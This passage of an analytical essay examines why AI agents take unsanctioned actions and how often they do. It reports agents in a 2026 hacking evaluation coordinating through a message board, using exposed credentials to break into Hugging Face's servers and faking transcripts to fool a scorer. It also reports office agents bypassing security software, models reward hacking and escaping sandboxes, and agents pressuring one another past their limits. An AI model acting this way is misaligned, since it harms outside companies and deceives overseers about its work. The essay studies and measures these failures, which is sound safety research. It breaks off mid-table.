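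One of the eleven case studies shows how too little access and too much can combine. The agent had no tool for deleting an email, but it could wipe its own mail client. A researcher who wasn't the agent's owner told it a fictional password and later asked it to delete the email containing the secret. The agent suggested some partial solutions, and after the researcher kept pressing, it raised the possibility of resetting its whole local email setup. The researcher approved the reset twice, and the agent carried it out.

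With an ordinary delete function, the agent could probably have removed one message and stopped. With less control of its machine, it couldn't have performed the reset. The missing narrow tool created the problem, and the broad access supplied a destructive way to solve it. (The researcher was also not entitled to authorise either action, which is a separate failure that changing the tools wouldn't fix.)

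The study had no comparison group with fewer tools or stricter permissions. It can still show that a failure is possible, and its detailed records can show which tool an agent used and what obstacles it met. Some limited claims about access are therefore reasonable even without a comparison group, such as the claim that an agent without email access can't email the wrong person.

But the study reports no failure rate, so it can't show how much rarer such failures would be with narrower access. An agent that accepted one bad request and refused a hundred others could produce the same case study as an agent that accepted all of them.

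The agents also rarely pursued projects on their own, although OpenClaw lets an agent act at regular check-ins and schedule its own work. People initiated most of what the agents did, and the agents usually asked for detailed instructions, including one that had been told to act autonomously. Scheduled jobs often failed until a software update on 10 February, which may partly explain this. Still, it is some evidence that wide access alone doesn't make an agent look for things to do.

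### The hundredfold effect of a different harness

The largest reported reduction in overstepping came from changing the harness and instructions. After the July intrusion, OpenAI built an evaluation of how readily a model compromises infrastructure outside its task while working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking challenges. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this tendency "can drop over 100x" when the model runs with the production ChatGPT harness and system prompt.

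The baseline was a short, generic system prompt of the kind OpenAI uses to evaluate research models. In its technical report, OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and, in one passage, names the Codex harness instead of the ChatGPT one. The phrase "can drop" also leaves open whether the reduction was as large in every comparison.

A ratio doesn't show how often the behaviour still occurs. A hundredfold reduction would leave a rate of 0.2% if the baseline were 20%, but 0.01% if it were 1%. Small rates also take many runs to measure. At 0.2%, a test of 500 runs would contain one compromise on average, so a difference of a few cases would change the ratio greatly. OpenAI doesn't report either rate or the number of runs, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its exact size.

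This effect comes from the model's surroundings and instructions as well as its permissions. OpenAI's production prompts for Codex encourage the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. Such a prompt changes what the model reads at each step without changing the network or its credentials. The harness also enforces permissions, so replacing it may have changed what the model could reach. A stricter harness could reduce successful compromises by blocking attempts, even if the model were just as likely to make them.

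OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the drop. Separating their effects would take four groups of runs on the same tasks, pairing each prompt (short or production) with each set of permissions (old or new). The drop would come mainly from instructions if the production prompt produced most of it even with the old permissions, and mainly from access if the short prompt did almost as well under the new permissions.

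Lee and colleagues' persistence prompts doubled the number of runs with violations, which also suggests that instructions matter a great deal. A harness can apparently push behaviour in either direction, which complicates comparisons between companies. Two agents with the same model and credentials may overstep at very different rates because one harness encourages its agent to stop and report a problem while the other encourages its agent to finish regardless.

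But instructions don't limit what a model can do if it disregards them. The agent at PocketOS deleted the database despite a standing rule against it. Even if a better prompt prevented 99 out of 100 compromises, the agent compromised in the remaining case would still have all the access the company had given it.

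## Why do agents overstep without being told to?

An agent may take an unsanctioned step because its instructions are unclear or conflict, or because the permitted route is blocked and it looks for another. Its task may have no legitimate solution, and it may have no accepted way to stop. Its training may have rewarded results regardless of how it got them, or other agents may have led it to take part. These causes often occur together, so a single incident rarely shows how much each contributed. The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 is unusually informative because it involved hundreds of agents whose written reasoning outsiders could read.

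### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's agents entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while working on ExploitGym's hacking challenges. Each challenge gives the agent software with a specified weakness. The agent must use that weakness to retrieve a secret string, called a flag, which proves that it got in. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access.

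In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reconstruct the agents' decisions from about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from 7 July, some with enough budget to run for days. On 8 July one of them concluded that its task was impossible because the specified weakness could never lead to the flag. It had noticed that other agents were downloading software through the same internal service and that it could leave messages there, so it asked them for help.

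Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. They soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, which was cheating but would have earned full marks. They held back because they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag they hadn't obtained through the specified weakness. OpenAI's scorer didn't check transcripts, so the agents gained nothing from their later efforts to get around such a check.

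On 9 July a second agent with the same task and a much larger budget took over the first agent's notes and began assigning work. Some agents tried to replace their target software with an easier version. Others tried to alter the records of their own runs or interfere with the scoring.

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. Early the next morning it found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. Hundreds of agents dropped their other projects to join in, and that afternoon one of them became able to run its own commands on the servers. The agents then spread through the company's systems, dividing the work among themselves.

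Many agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at about the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something external shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI says its staff connected the intrusion to their own agents on 20 July.

About 1,200 agents used the message board during this period, sending over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

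Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was spreading joined it, but this rate covers only agents that had already found the board. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, at most 6% of them used the board and at most 3.5% joined the attack.

### Tasks without a legitimate solution

Before the intrusion, none of OpenAI's models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those 198 were 22% of all the tasks, but OpenAI found that they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. If the 93% counts each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

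(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Being stuck clearly mattered, but part of this ratio probably reflects how long the agents ran. An agent stops once it solves its task, but a stuck one may run for days and have many more chances to find the board. OpenAI also says the agents mainly responsible had used a very large amount of reasoning. The figures therefore don't show how much more willing a stuck agent was to break the rules in any given hour.

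An unsolved task isn't necessarily impossible. Wijk and colleagues call a task impossible if nobody could reach the flag through the specified weakness. ExploitGym's developers didn't intend this fault and couldn't always detect it, but they estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs have it. If the same share applies to tasks, about 270 to 360 are impossible, well over the 198 that earlier models left unsolved. Unless the estimate is too high, those models must have produced correct flags for some impossible tasks, presumably without using the specified weakness.

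An agent with an impossible task could have reported the problem and stopped, but OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up. Only a flag could earn a pass, so an honest report would presumably have scored the same as any other failure.

Giving agents an accepted way to stop doesn't fully prevent overstepping. The agents in Lee and colleagues' study always had that option, yet they often broke the rules even when they weren't prompted to persist.

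### Rules that agents understood and broke

Unclear instructions explain little of the Hugging Face intrusion. The ExploitGym prompt limited agents to the specified weakness, with a warning that they would fail if they used any other approach. Wijk and colleagues used AI models to search between 10 and 30 transcripts for signs that agents misunderstood these instructions. The agents often wrote that they or others were doing something unintended, and the search found no agent that thought hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent noted that the exploit was outside the intended scope, then wrote: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

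A few agents refused some or all of the activity. One decided it was malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept using stolen credentials but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. OpenAI quotes two more agents that declined after reading the board, and reports that some took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. Neither investigation gives a total for refusals. Since over 90% of the 533 active agents joined, at most about 53 stayed out, and some may have been busy with something else.

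Agents that recognised a problem also didn't report it. Across all the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that tried. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their task. Others saw no way to reach anyone, but didn't look for one.

In Anthropic's hacking tests, Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly assumed that a real company was part of the exercise. A clearer statement of scope might have corrected that mistake, but it would have given most of the OpenAI agents no new information.

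Clear instructions can still conflict. In an impossible ExploitGym task, an agent couldn't obtain the flag using only the specified weakness. Most agents on the board put the flag first and treated the restriction as something a scorer might check. OpenAI's long-running model faced a conflict between its instructions and the rules of the contest it had entered. Clearer instructions might have helped more in AISI's July tests, where the agents had to infer how they could use the internet.

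### Pressure and obstacles in office work

Agents in ExploitGym are told to hack, so the results may not carry over to ordinary jobs. In March 2026, Irregular, a company that tests AI security, published *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, which describes agents doing office work in a simulated company. The agents ran on publicly available models from leading AI companies, which Irregular doesn't name.

In the first scenario, an employee asked who the next chief executive would be, and the answer was in a restricted report. One agent managed the research and a second did the searching. The second agent found that only administrators could open the report, apologised and stopped. But the managing agent's standing instructions included "Do not take no for an answer!", and it was supposed to make its subordinates work creatively around obstacles. It invented an emergency involving a furious board and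 ordered the second agent to exploit any weakness it could find. The second agent found one, gained administrator access and retrieved the report.

In the second scenario, an attacker asked a backup agent to download a file that contained malware, and security software blocked the download. The agent was likely to refuse at that point, but its instructions were that downloads were urgent and that it should not accept errors for any reason. In one run, it found an administrator's password in an unrelated script, used it to switch off the protection and completed the download.

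In the third, a malicious user asked two agents to write a social media post containing a password, and claimed management had approved it. The agents refused in most runs. In others, the agent writing the post persuaded the one reviewing it to go along with the request. When a filter caught the password, the agents sometimes disguised it until the post got through.

Irregular doesn't report how many runs it did or how many went wrong, so its tests show only that such behaviour is possible. Two of the three scenarios also began with misuse, although the agents themselves chose to get round the security controls. The first scenario is the best example of an agent overstepping during an innocent request, but even there the instructions came close to telling it to. Irregular argues that developers commonly write such instructions to make agents more effective. If so, some developers may be encouraging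 unsanctioned actions without realising it.

Irregular names four contributing factors: freedom to run general commands, instructions that encourage initiative, obstacles or security-related hints in the environment, and agents that keep pushing each other to continue. Irregular didn't remove these factors one at a time, so its tests can't show which were necessary. Lee and colleagues' experiment with persistence prompts is better evidence about pressure, because the model and tasks stayed the same.

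How an agent responds to an obstacle probably depends on what the obstacle looks like to it. Irregular's agents usually stopped when a message named the security software or filter that had blocked them. This is consistent with Lian and colleagues' results on explicit policy refusals.

### Training that rewards the result

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader (often a program or another model) scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader checks only the final result, it gives an unauthorised shortcut the same score as legitimate work.

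Suppose that legitimate attempts at a hard task succeed 10% of the time and a shortcut succeeds 60% of the time. A success scores one point, but a shortcut scores zero if the grader detects it, which happens with probability d. The shortcut then earns 0.6(1 − d) points on average, compared with 0.1 for legitimate work, so training favours the shortcut unless the grader detects it more than 83% of the time.

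If the task is impossible, legitimate work earns no reward, so taking a shortcut has a higher expected reward unless the grader detects every shortcut. But if the grader gives 0.3 points for correctly reporting that the task is broken, it needs to detect only half the shortcuts for honesty to have the higher expected reward. One of OpenAI's changes since the intrusion roughly follows this idea. The company is expanding its use of graders that reward models for recognising broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

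Reward hacking is getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not want. In a well-known early example, an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to circle and collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

OpenAI found more elaborate cases among its recent models. One agent that had to recreate a software package used a flaw in its testing interface to copy the original into its submission, and received a high reward. It had questioned whether this was allowed before doing it.

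Complex cheating became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the internal model behind the intrusion. Most of it involved looking for hidden files or evaluation code, inspecting network settings and testing the limits of the available tools. Training then reinforced this behaviour, and OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to use similar methods on ExploitGym. The similarity makes this plausible, but OpenAI didn't compare the model with an otherwise identical one that had never been rewarded for this behaviour.

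### Testing for reward-seeking

Reward hacking is different from reward-seeking, in which a model works out what the grader would reward and acts on that. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) gives examples of each without the other. The boat reward hacked without having any concept of a grader. A coding model is reward-seeking if it considers faking its test results and decides against it only because a grader might notice, even though it hasn't reward hacked.

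The second model would be hard to detect because it behaves exactly like an honest one as long as it thinks the grader rewards honesty. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this by changing what models believed about their graders. They made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other the preferences were reversed. The difference between the copies showed how much the model's behaviour depended on its beliefs about the grader.

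The researchers applied this to versions of o3, a model OpenAI released in April 2025, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to either keep a promise to its supervisor or break it to complete a task. An earlier version broke the promise in 40% of trials when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and in 24% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the rates were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Each rate is based on about 300 trials.

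The differences between the rates are more informative than the rates themselves. For the earlier version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original level, perhaps because all the documents drew attention to honesty.

Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of programming style. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions of o3 increasingly followed the style they believed the grader preferred. When the documents instead described a disagreement between two parties other than the grader, training made little difference. This helps rule out that the model had simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences.

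Training a model to reward hack also seems to make it more reward-seeking. OpenAI's open-weights model gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version that had learned to cheat on tests shifted by 86.

These results may not apply to every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3 and didn't find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but its training may have been too different from o3's to produce the effect. The o3 versions in the original study also lacked the safety training a released model would have had.

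### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) sets out Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during training. It measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test explanations they had previously argued about only in words. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

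Suppose a training run splits a million attempts evenly across its environments. A trick that works in only one environment can earn rewards in up to 100,000 attempts if there are ten environments, but in only 100 if there are 10,000. A model that always tries to work out what the grader rewards could benefit in all million attempts, however many environments there are.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier study of a simplified mathematical model, suggests how much variety this might take. It found that reward-seeking could take over even if it was very rare at the start, provided that the training was varied enough. The boundary was close to a straight line when both quantities were on logarithmic scales. If p is the initial probability of reward-seeking and D is the variety needed for it to win, this means that

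D ≈ Cp⁻ᵏ

where C and k are positive constants. If k were 1, reward-seeking that started out ten times as rare would need ten times as much variety.

Developers usually train models in varied environments so that they learn general skills instead of narrow tricks. If the prediction is right, this variety could also make reward-seeking more common. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that correctly predicts its grader can score as well as an honest one in every environment. Adding more environments therefore wouldn't necessarily remove reward-seeking.

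### Did the agents want answers or information about the scorer?

Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, an early account of the intrusion, said that OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face to steal a benchmark's answers. OpenAI also describes attempts to look up solutions online as a main cause. Wijk and colleagues put more weight on the agents' attempts to learn how the scorer worked.

They had AI models classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

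| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---:|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Nearly all of the agents gave both of the top two reasons, so those counts barely distinguish between the explanations. The classifier also judged each agent's main reason, which was the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. These figures are rough because Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check the classifications carefully and the two reasons often overlapped. For example, an agent might have wanted another run's records to see how the scorer had treated that run.

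The sequence of events supports their reading better than the table does. The agents already knew how to calculate their flags before the attack, so a stolen flag would have been of little use to them. They lacked a way to pass the check they imagined. At least 20% of the agents also showed clear interest in altering their own transcripts, and at least 96 transcripts contained fake tool results, apparently small tests of the method. In every case of planned tampering that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer.

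OpenAI agrees that many agents kept going after they had the right flag because of what they believed about the grader. The two accounts differ mostly in emphasis, but the difference matters for prevention, because better protection for the answers would have done little to stop agents that already had them. Under OpenAI's real scoring rule, those agents could have cheated at once without entering anyone else's systems, though the rule would also have rewarded the cheating.

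The agents' beliefs about a grader shaped much of their behaviour, which fits Højmark and colleagues' description of reward-seeking fairly well. The description is a weaker fit for cases where agents gave up their own chances of success to help others.

### Influence from other agents

Several projects on the board needed an agent to risk its own run. For example, to learn about the scorer, an agent might have to submit its work early and leave behind a program to report what happened. Agents recruited volunteers, sometimes pressuring them considerably, and preferred those that were nearly out of budget.

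Many volunteers believed they had little to lose, because they had already seen their calculated flag and thought the scorer would disqualify them for it. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated to end its run, but agreed after others pressed it, reasoning that its prospects were already close to zero. Such a sacrifice is compatible with reward-seeking, since an agent that expects to fail gives up almost nothing. But agents also shared discoveries when they saw no benefit for their own task, which seeking their own reward alone doesn't explain.

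OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began as a side effect of training agents to work in teams. Some agents learned to use tools for delegating work, and in rare cases agents without those tools found their own ways to communicate. The first known message dates from 12 May, when an agent in training asked others for a missing file. OpenAI found that serious cases, such as sharing data, became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the intrusion.

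Schoen, who worked on the reward-seeking study, notes that its models almost certainly had no such team training. Results from o3 may therefore be weak evidence of how newer models treat requests from one another. Schoen considers the agents that did not act like simple reward-seekers the most important thing to investigate.

An agent can also mistake another agent's request for permission. One agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised, and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and continued, although neither agent had the right to authorise anything. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust instructions from agents that aren't entitled to give them.

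Direct orders probably explain only part of the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that traced back to one main coordinator. But only 25 of the 100 agents in the table gave an assignment or division of labour as a reason for joining. Participation rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90% after one of them confirmed that it could read Hugging Face's files. Many agents seem to have joined because others had shown them a promising method.

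Other agents could also restrain an agent. One agent found that it could send email from a system the group had broken into, and considered asking the owner of a private dataset for access. It first asked the board for consent. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first agent dropped the idea. Both agents were taking part in the attack on Hugging Face, so their objection to manipulating a person didn't extend to breaking into a company's servers.

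### Is "motive" the right word?

Some people object that words such as "motive" and "altruism" attribute too much to a system that is only completing its task. The agents' task in ExploitGym was to break into software and retrieve a flag, and they kept trying to do so. The models learned to write from human text, which could explain why their excited messages sound human. Sam (2026), in *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices*, describes a related sceptical view that the hacking incidents are signs of careless security and testing, or even publicity stunts, rather than evidence that AI developers are losing control of their systems.

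Careless security and the model's behaviour both contributed. OpenAI accepts that it ran the evaluation without safeguards it uses elsewhere, including the production harness and prompt, which can cut such compromises a hundredfold. But poor security can't explain why the agents on the board came so disproportionately from unsolved tasks, since agents with solvable tasks took part in the same evaluation.

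The usual reply to the objection about "motive" is that the label doesn't change what developers have to prevent. That is right about the immediate harm, because Hugging Face had to revoke credentials and secure servers regardless of what anyone called the agents' reasoning. The reply also doesn't depend on what the agents wrote about themselves, which is imperfect evidence because, as Højmark and colleagues note, a model's written reasoning often doesn't match its final action.

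The cause of the behaviour still matters when developers choose a remedy, and they can investigate it without deciding whether a model wants anything. Højmark and colleagues defined reward-seeking by how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. Suppose two coding models fake their test results, one because it expects the grader to reward this and the other because training left it with the habit. Convincing both models that the grader now penalises fakes should stop the first but might not affect the second. The first might start again if it concluded that nobody was grading its work.

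## How is the rate of unintended actions measured?

A developer who wants to know whether a remedy works has to compare how often agents overstep with it and without it. That takes a count of violations, meaning unintended or unsanctioned actions, whichever the researchers are studying, and a denominator. Suppose an agent makes N runs, which contain A actions, last H hours in total and complete C tasks. If V violations occur, spread over R of the runs, and people step in I times, the common measures are:

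- share of runs with a violation = R / N
- violations per action = V / A
- violations per hour = V / H
- violations per completed task = V / C
- human interventions per step = I / A, counting each action as a step

### Two agents, five rankings

A company might give the same 1,000 tasks to agent A, which gives up early when a task looks hard, and agent B, which keeps going and usually finishes.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
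|---|---:|---:|
| Runs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Actions | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Hours | 200 | 400 |
| Completed tasks | 300 | 900 |
| Violations | 20 | 50 |
| Runs with a violation | 20 | 30 |
| Human interventions | 400 | 500 |
| **Share of runs with a violation** | 2% | 3% |
| **Violations per 1,000 actions** | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| **Violations per 100 hours** | 10 | 12.5 |
| **Violations per 100 completed tasks** | 6.7 | 5.6 |
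| **Interventions per 100 steps** | 2.0 | 0.5 |

Agent B looks worse per run and per hour, but better per action and per completed task. A company that needs a fixed amount of work done should probably care most about the rate per completed task, because somebody still has to do the 700 tasks that agent A abandoned. A company deciding how many people should watch its agents needs the hourly rate.

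Some of these rates can change even when what the agent does wrong stays the same. If agent B read enough extra files to double its number of actions, its rate per action would halve. If it ran 2.5 times as fast, its violations per 100 hours would rise from 12.5 to about 31. The intervention rate is the hardest to interpret, because a low rate may mean that the agent needed little help or that nobody was paying attention.

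The numerator also depends on how violations are counted. The script that reportedly deleted 48,218 live files in September was one tool call, so it could count as one violation, or as tens of thousands if each file is counted separately. None of the five measures reflects severity. Dehghantanha proposes additional metrics for attacks on agents, including Time-to-Contain, which evaluators could compute from transcripts.

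### Planted opportunities

Violations are rare in ordinary work, so researchers design tests to elicit them. A recent example is Siren, described in Anthropic's post *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026). Siren gives an agent a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and places something useful for the task outside it, such as a file or a credential. A second, secure sandbox surrounds the first, so an escape puts no real systems at risk.

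*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese technology site DoNews, gives the fullest breakdown of the results. The test has 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios. The agent may be told to search for something or that the job is urgent, but it is never asked to leave the sandbox or given permission to use anything outside it.

Siren distinguishes between reaching outside the sandbox, using something found there, and using it without reasonable grounds for thinking this was allowed. Anthropic counts the third as misaligned. Claude Mythos 5 did this in 25.8% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, and the newer Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2 in 0.6% to 1.6%. But the Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2 still reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios.

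Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, finds the low misuse rate reassuring. That is fair when measuring harm, but leaving a sandbox without permission can be an unsanctioned action even if the agent takes nothing. If such exits are counted as unsanctioned, the higher figure is the relevant one.

Some of the agents may not have known where the boundary was. When Anthropic added a system prompt that described the sandbox and its limits and told the agent to stop and report if it lacked permission, the models reached outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often. For the newest models, the rate fell to about 2% or less.

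The main error comes from treating a Siren score as a rate for ordinary work. A violation of this kind requires an opportunity, so

violations per run = P(opportunity) × P(violation, given an opportunity)

Siren estimates only the second factor, how often an agent misuses what it finds. Suppose that rate is 1%. If the agent finds something it could misuse in one ordinary run in 100, one run in 10,000 will contain a violation. If it finds something only once in 10,000 runs, one run in a million will. The Siren score would be the same in both cases, and Anthropic itself warns against reading it as a real-world probability.

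Comparisons between models on the same test are more reliable, because every model has the same opportunities to overstep. Even so, Anthropic isn't sure why its newer models do better, though it suspects that training on respecting boundaries helped. If that training resembled Siren's scenarios, the models' scores could have improved more than their behaviour elsewhere.

### What a clean record can prove

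When Anthropic combined the improved prompt with auto mode and a tool for reporting sandbox flaws, misaligned use fell to 0.1% for Mythos 5 and to zero for the other five models. The true rates for those five could still be above zero.

If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean record is the p for which

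(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, this is very close to p = 3/n, so statisticians call it the rule of three. After 3,000 runs with no incidents, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.1%, or 1,000 incidents a day at a million runs a day. It could also be zero, and the test can't distinguish between the two. To lower the upper limit to one incident a day, the company would need about three million clean runs.

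This calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that the test runs resemble real ones, that they don't influence one another, and that the graders notice every violation. If the graders noticed only 80% of violations, the upper limit on the violation rate after 3,000 apparently clean runs would rise from 0.1% to 0.125%.

By the same rule, if each model went through 1,700 Siren scenarios once, a score of zero would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.18% in scenarios of that kind. That limit is too low if scenarios that share a sandbox tend to produce the same result.

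### Replaying past conversations

Testing a model on real requests avoids having to guess how often each temptation to misbehave arises. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes one such test, OpenAI's Deployment Simulation from June 2026. The researchers pick a random user message from conversations that people had with an older model, keep the conversation up to that point and have the new model write the next response. Another model checks the response for particular kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad responses serves as a forecast, which the researchers can compare with the rate in real use after release.

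The researchers tested this method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, with identifying details removed. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including forbidden content and deception about the model's own work. They fixed these forecasts before looking at the outcomes, but had improved the method after the model's release.

The most accurate forecast was for lying about tools. GPT-5.2 did this in 65 of every 100,000 turns, where a turn is one response to a user. The simulation predicted that the rate would rise to 198 for GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 207. Across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

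The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

Williams and colleagues also compared their method with the simplest forecast, that rates would stay the same as the previous model's. Simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 categories, but it was not better on average. It was closer for 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half. The method is therefore most useful for spotting large changes, which developers most need to know about before a release.

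To find the source of the forecast errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the conversations were unchanged, so any difference from its real behaviour had to come from the replay itself. Most of the largest errors came from the replay. The researchers estimate that with a perfect copy of the real environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

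An accurate copy is much harder to make for agents than for chatbots. A chatbot's next response depends mainly on the conversation, but an agent may make hundreds of tool calls whose results depend on files, databases and websites that have since changed. Testing an unreleased model on the live systems could cause the damage the test is supposed to predict. The main ChatGPT study excluded Codex, so the accuracy it found doesn't apply to coding agents.

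For agents, the researchers had another model simulate the tool results, and tested this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using Codex. The simulating model could consult the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only versions of network services. A judge model then saw the real and simulated continuations side by side and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulation 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model didn't have the extra material, the judge chose the simulation only 11.6% of the time.

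Access to the original run also lets the simulator reproduce failures, such as a lost connection. Agents often misbehave after a tool fails unexpectedly, so a simulation in which everything worked would probably make them look too safe.

Replaying conversations can still miss rare disasters. The researchers point out that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a replay of one million. Even their check for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real turns could rule out only those more common than about one in 35,000.

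Outsiders also lack access to the best data, which are private. Williams and colleagues repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still good enough for a rough estimate of how a chatbot behaves. They say researchers would have to check separately whether this approach works for agents.

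### Live traffic and false alarms

After release, a company can measure what agents do in real use. It usually takes a sample, has a model flag suspicious actions and then has people check some of the flags. Anthropic reports a result of this kind for Mythos 5.1. Unsanctioned actions such as starting other agents with their permission checks disabled occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. (A completion is one response from the model.)

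No simulation is necessary, so the detector is the main source of error. Suppose one action in 10,000 is bad, and a detector catches 80% of bad actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of good ones. In a million actions, it would catch 80 of the 100 bad ones but also flag about 1,000 good ones. More than nine in ten alarms would be false, even though the detector classifies about 99.9% of actions correctly.

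Someone who took every alarm at face value would report a rate of 0.108%, almost 11 times the true rate of 0.01%. If s is the share of bad actions that the detector catches and f is the share of good actions that it flags, the correction is

true rate = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

With the exact values of s and f, this gives 0.01%. If the company believed f was 0.09% instead of 0.1%, it would get a rate more than twice the true one. If it believed f was 0.11%, it would get a negative rate, which is impossible. When bad actions are this rare, a small error in f can change the estimate by more than the true rate itself.

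People can remove the false alarms by reading all 1,080 flagged actions, but the 20 bad actions that the detector missed would remain among nearly 999,000 unflagged ones. A reviewer choosing unflagged actions at random would have to read about 50,000, on average, to find one of them. A published rate that includes only confirmed alarms is therefore a minimum. Estimating how far it is below the true rate requires reading many unflagged actions or running a separate test with planted violations.

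### Searching stored transcripts

A company can also search old transcripts for something it didn't know to look for at the time. The search can cover far more runs than people could watch live, but a narrow search may miss cases. For example, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the first search in its review of cyber tests covered about 141,000 transcripts but overlooked a set of runs with internet access, and so missed a fourth incident.

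Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is good evidence that such incidents were rare in Anthropic's records, as long as the first scan didn't miss any.

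Dividing four by 481 million wouldn't give a useful rate, because the search was intentionally broad and included many runs in which an agent had no way to reach an outsider's system. A better denominator would be the number of runs with an open connection, since only those could have produced such an incident.

### Rates in system cards

Developers publish many of their safety results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, covers different kinds of overstepping separately. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes its sections on impossible tasks, behaviour in pilot use, sandbox escapes and publishing harmful content to package registries, the public libraries from which programmers download code. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports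 that Mythos 5.2 was less likely to escape in controlled tests. The clearest figures on this come from Siren, which Anthropic described two weeks later.

An older card, for Claude Mythos Preview, included a test of destructive actions on production systems. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the card's findings, gives failure rates of 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic also replayed parts of Claude Code transcripts, a method similar to OpenAI's, and found that the final version of Mythos Preview was less destructive than Opus 4.6.

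These published rates have little in common except the percentage sign:

| Model | What the rate counts | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---:|---|
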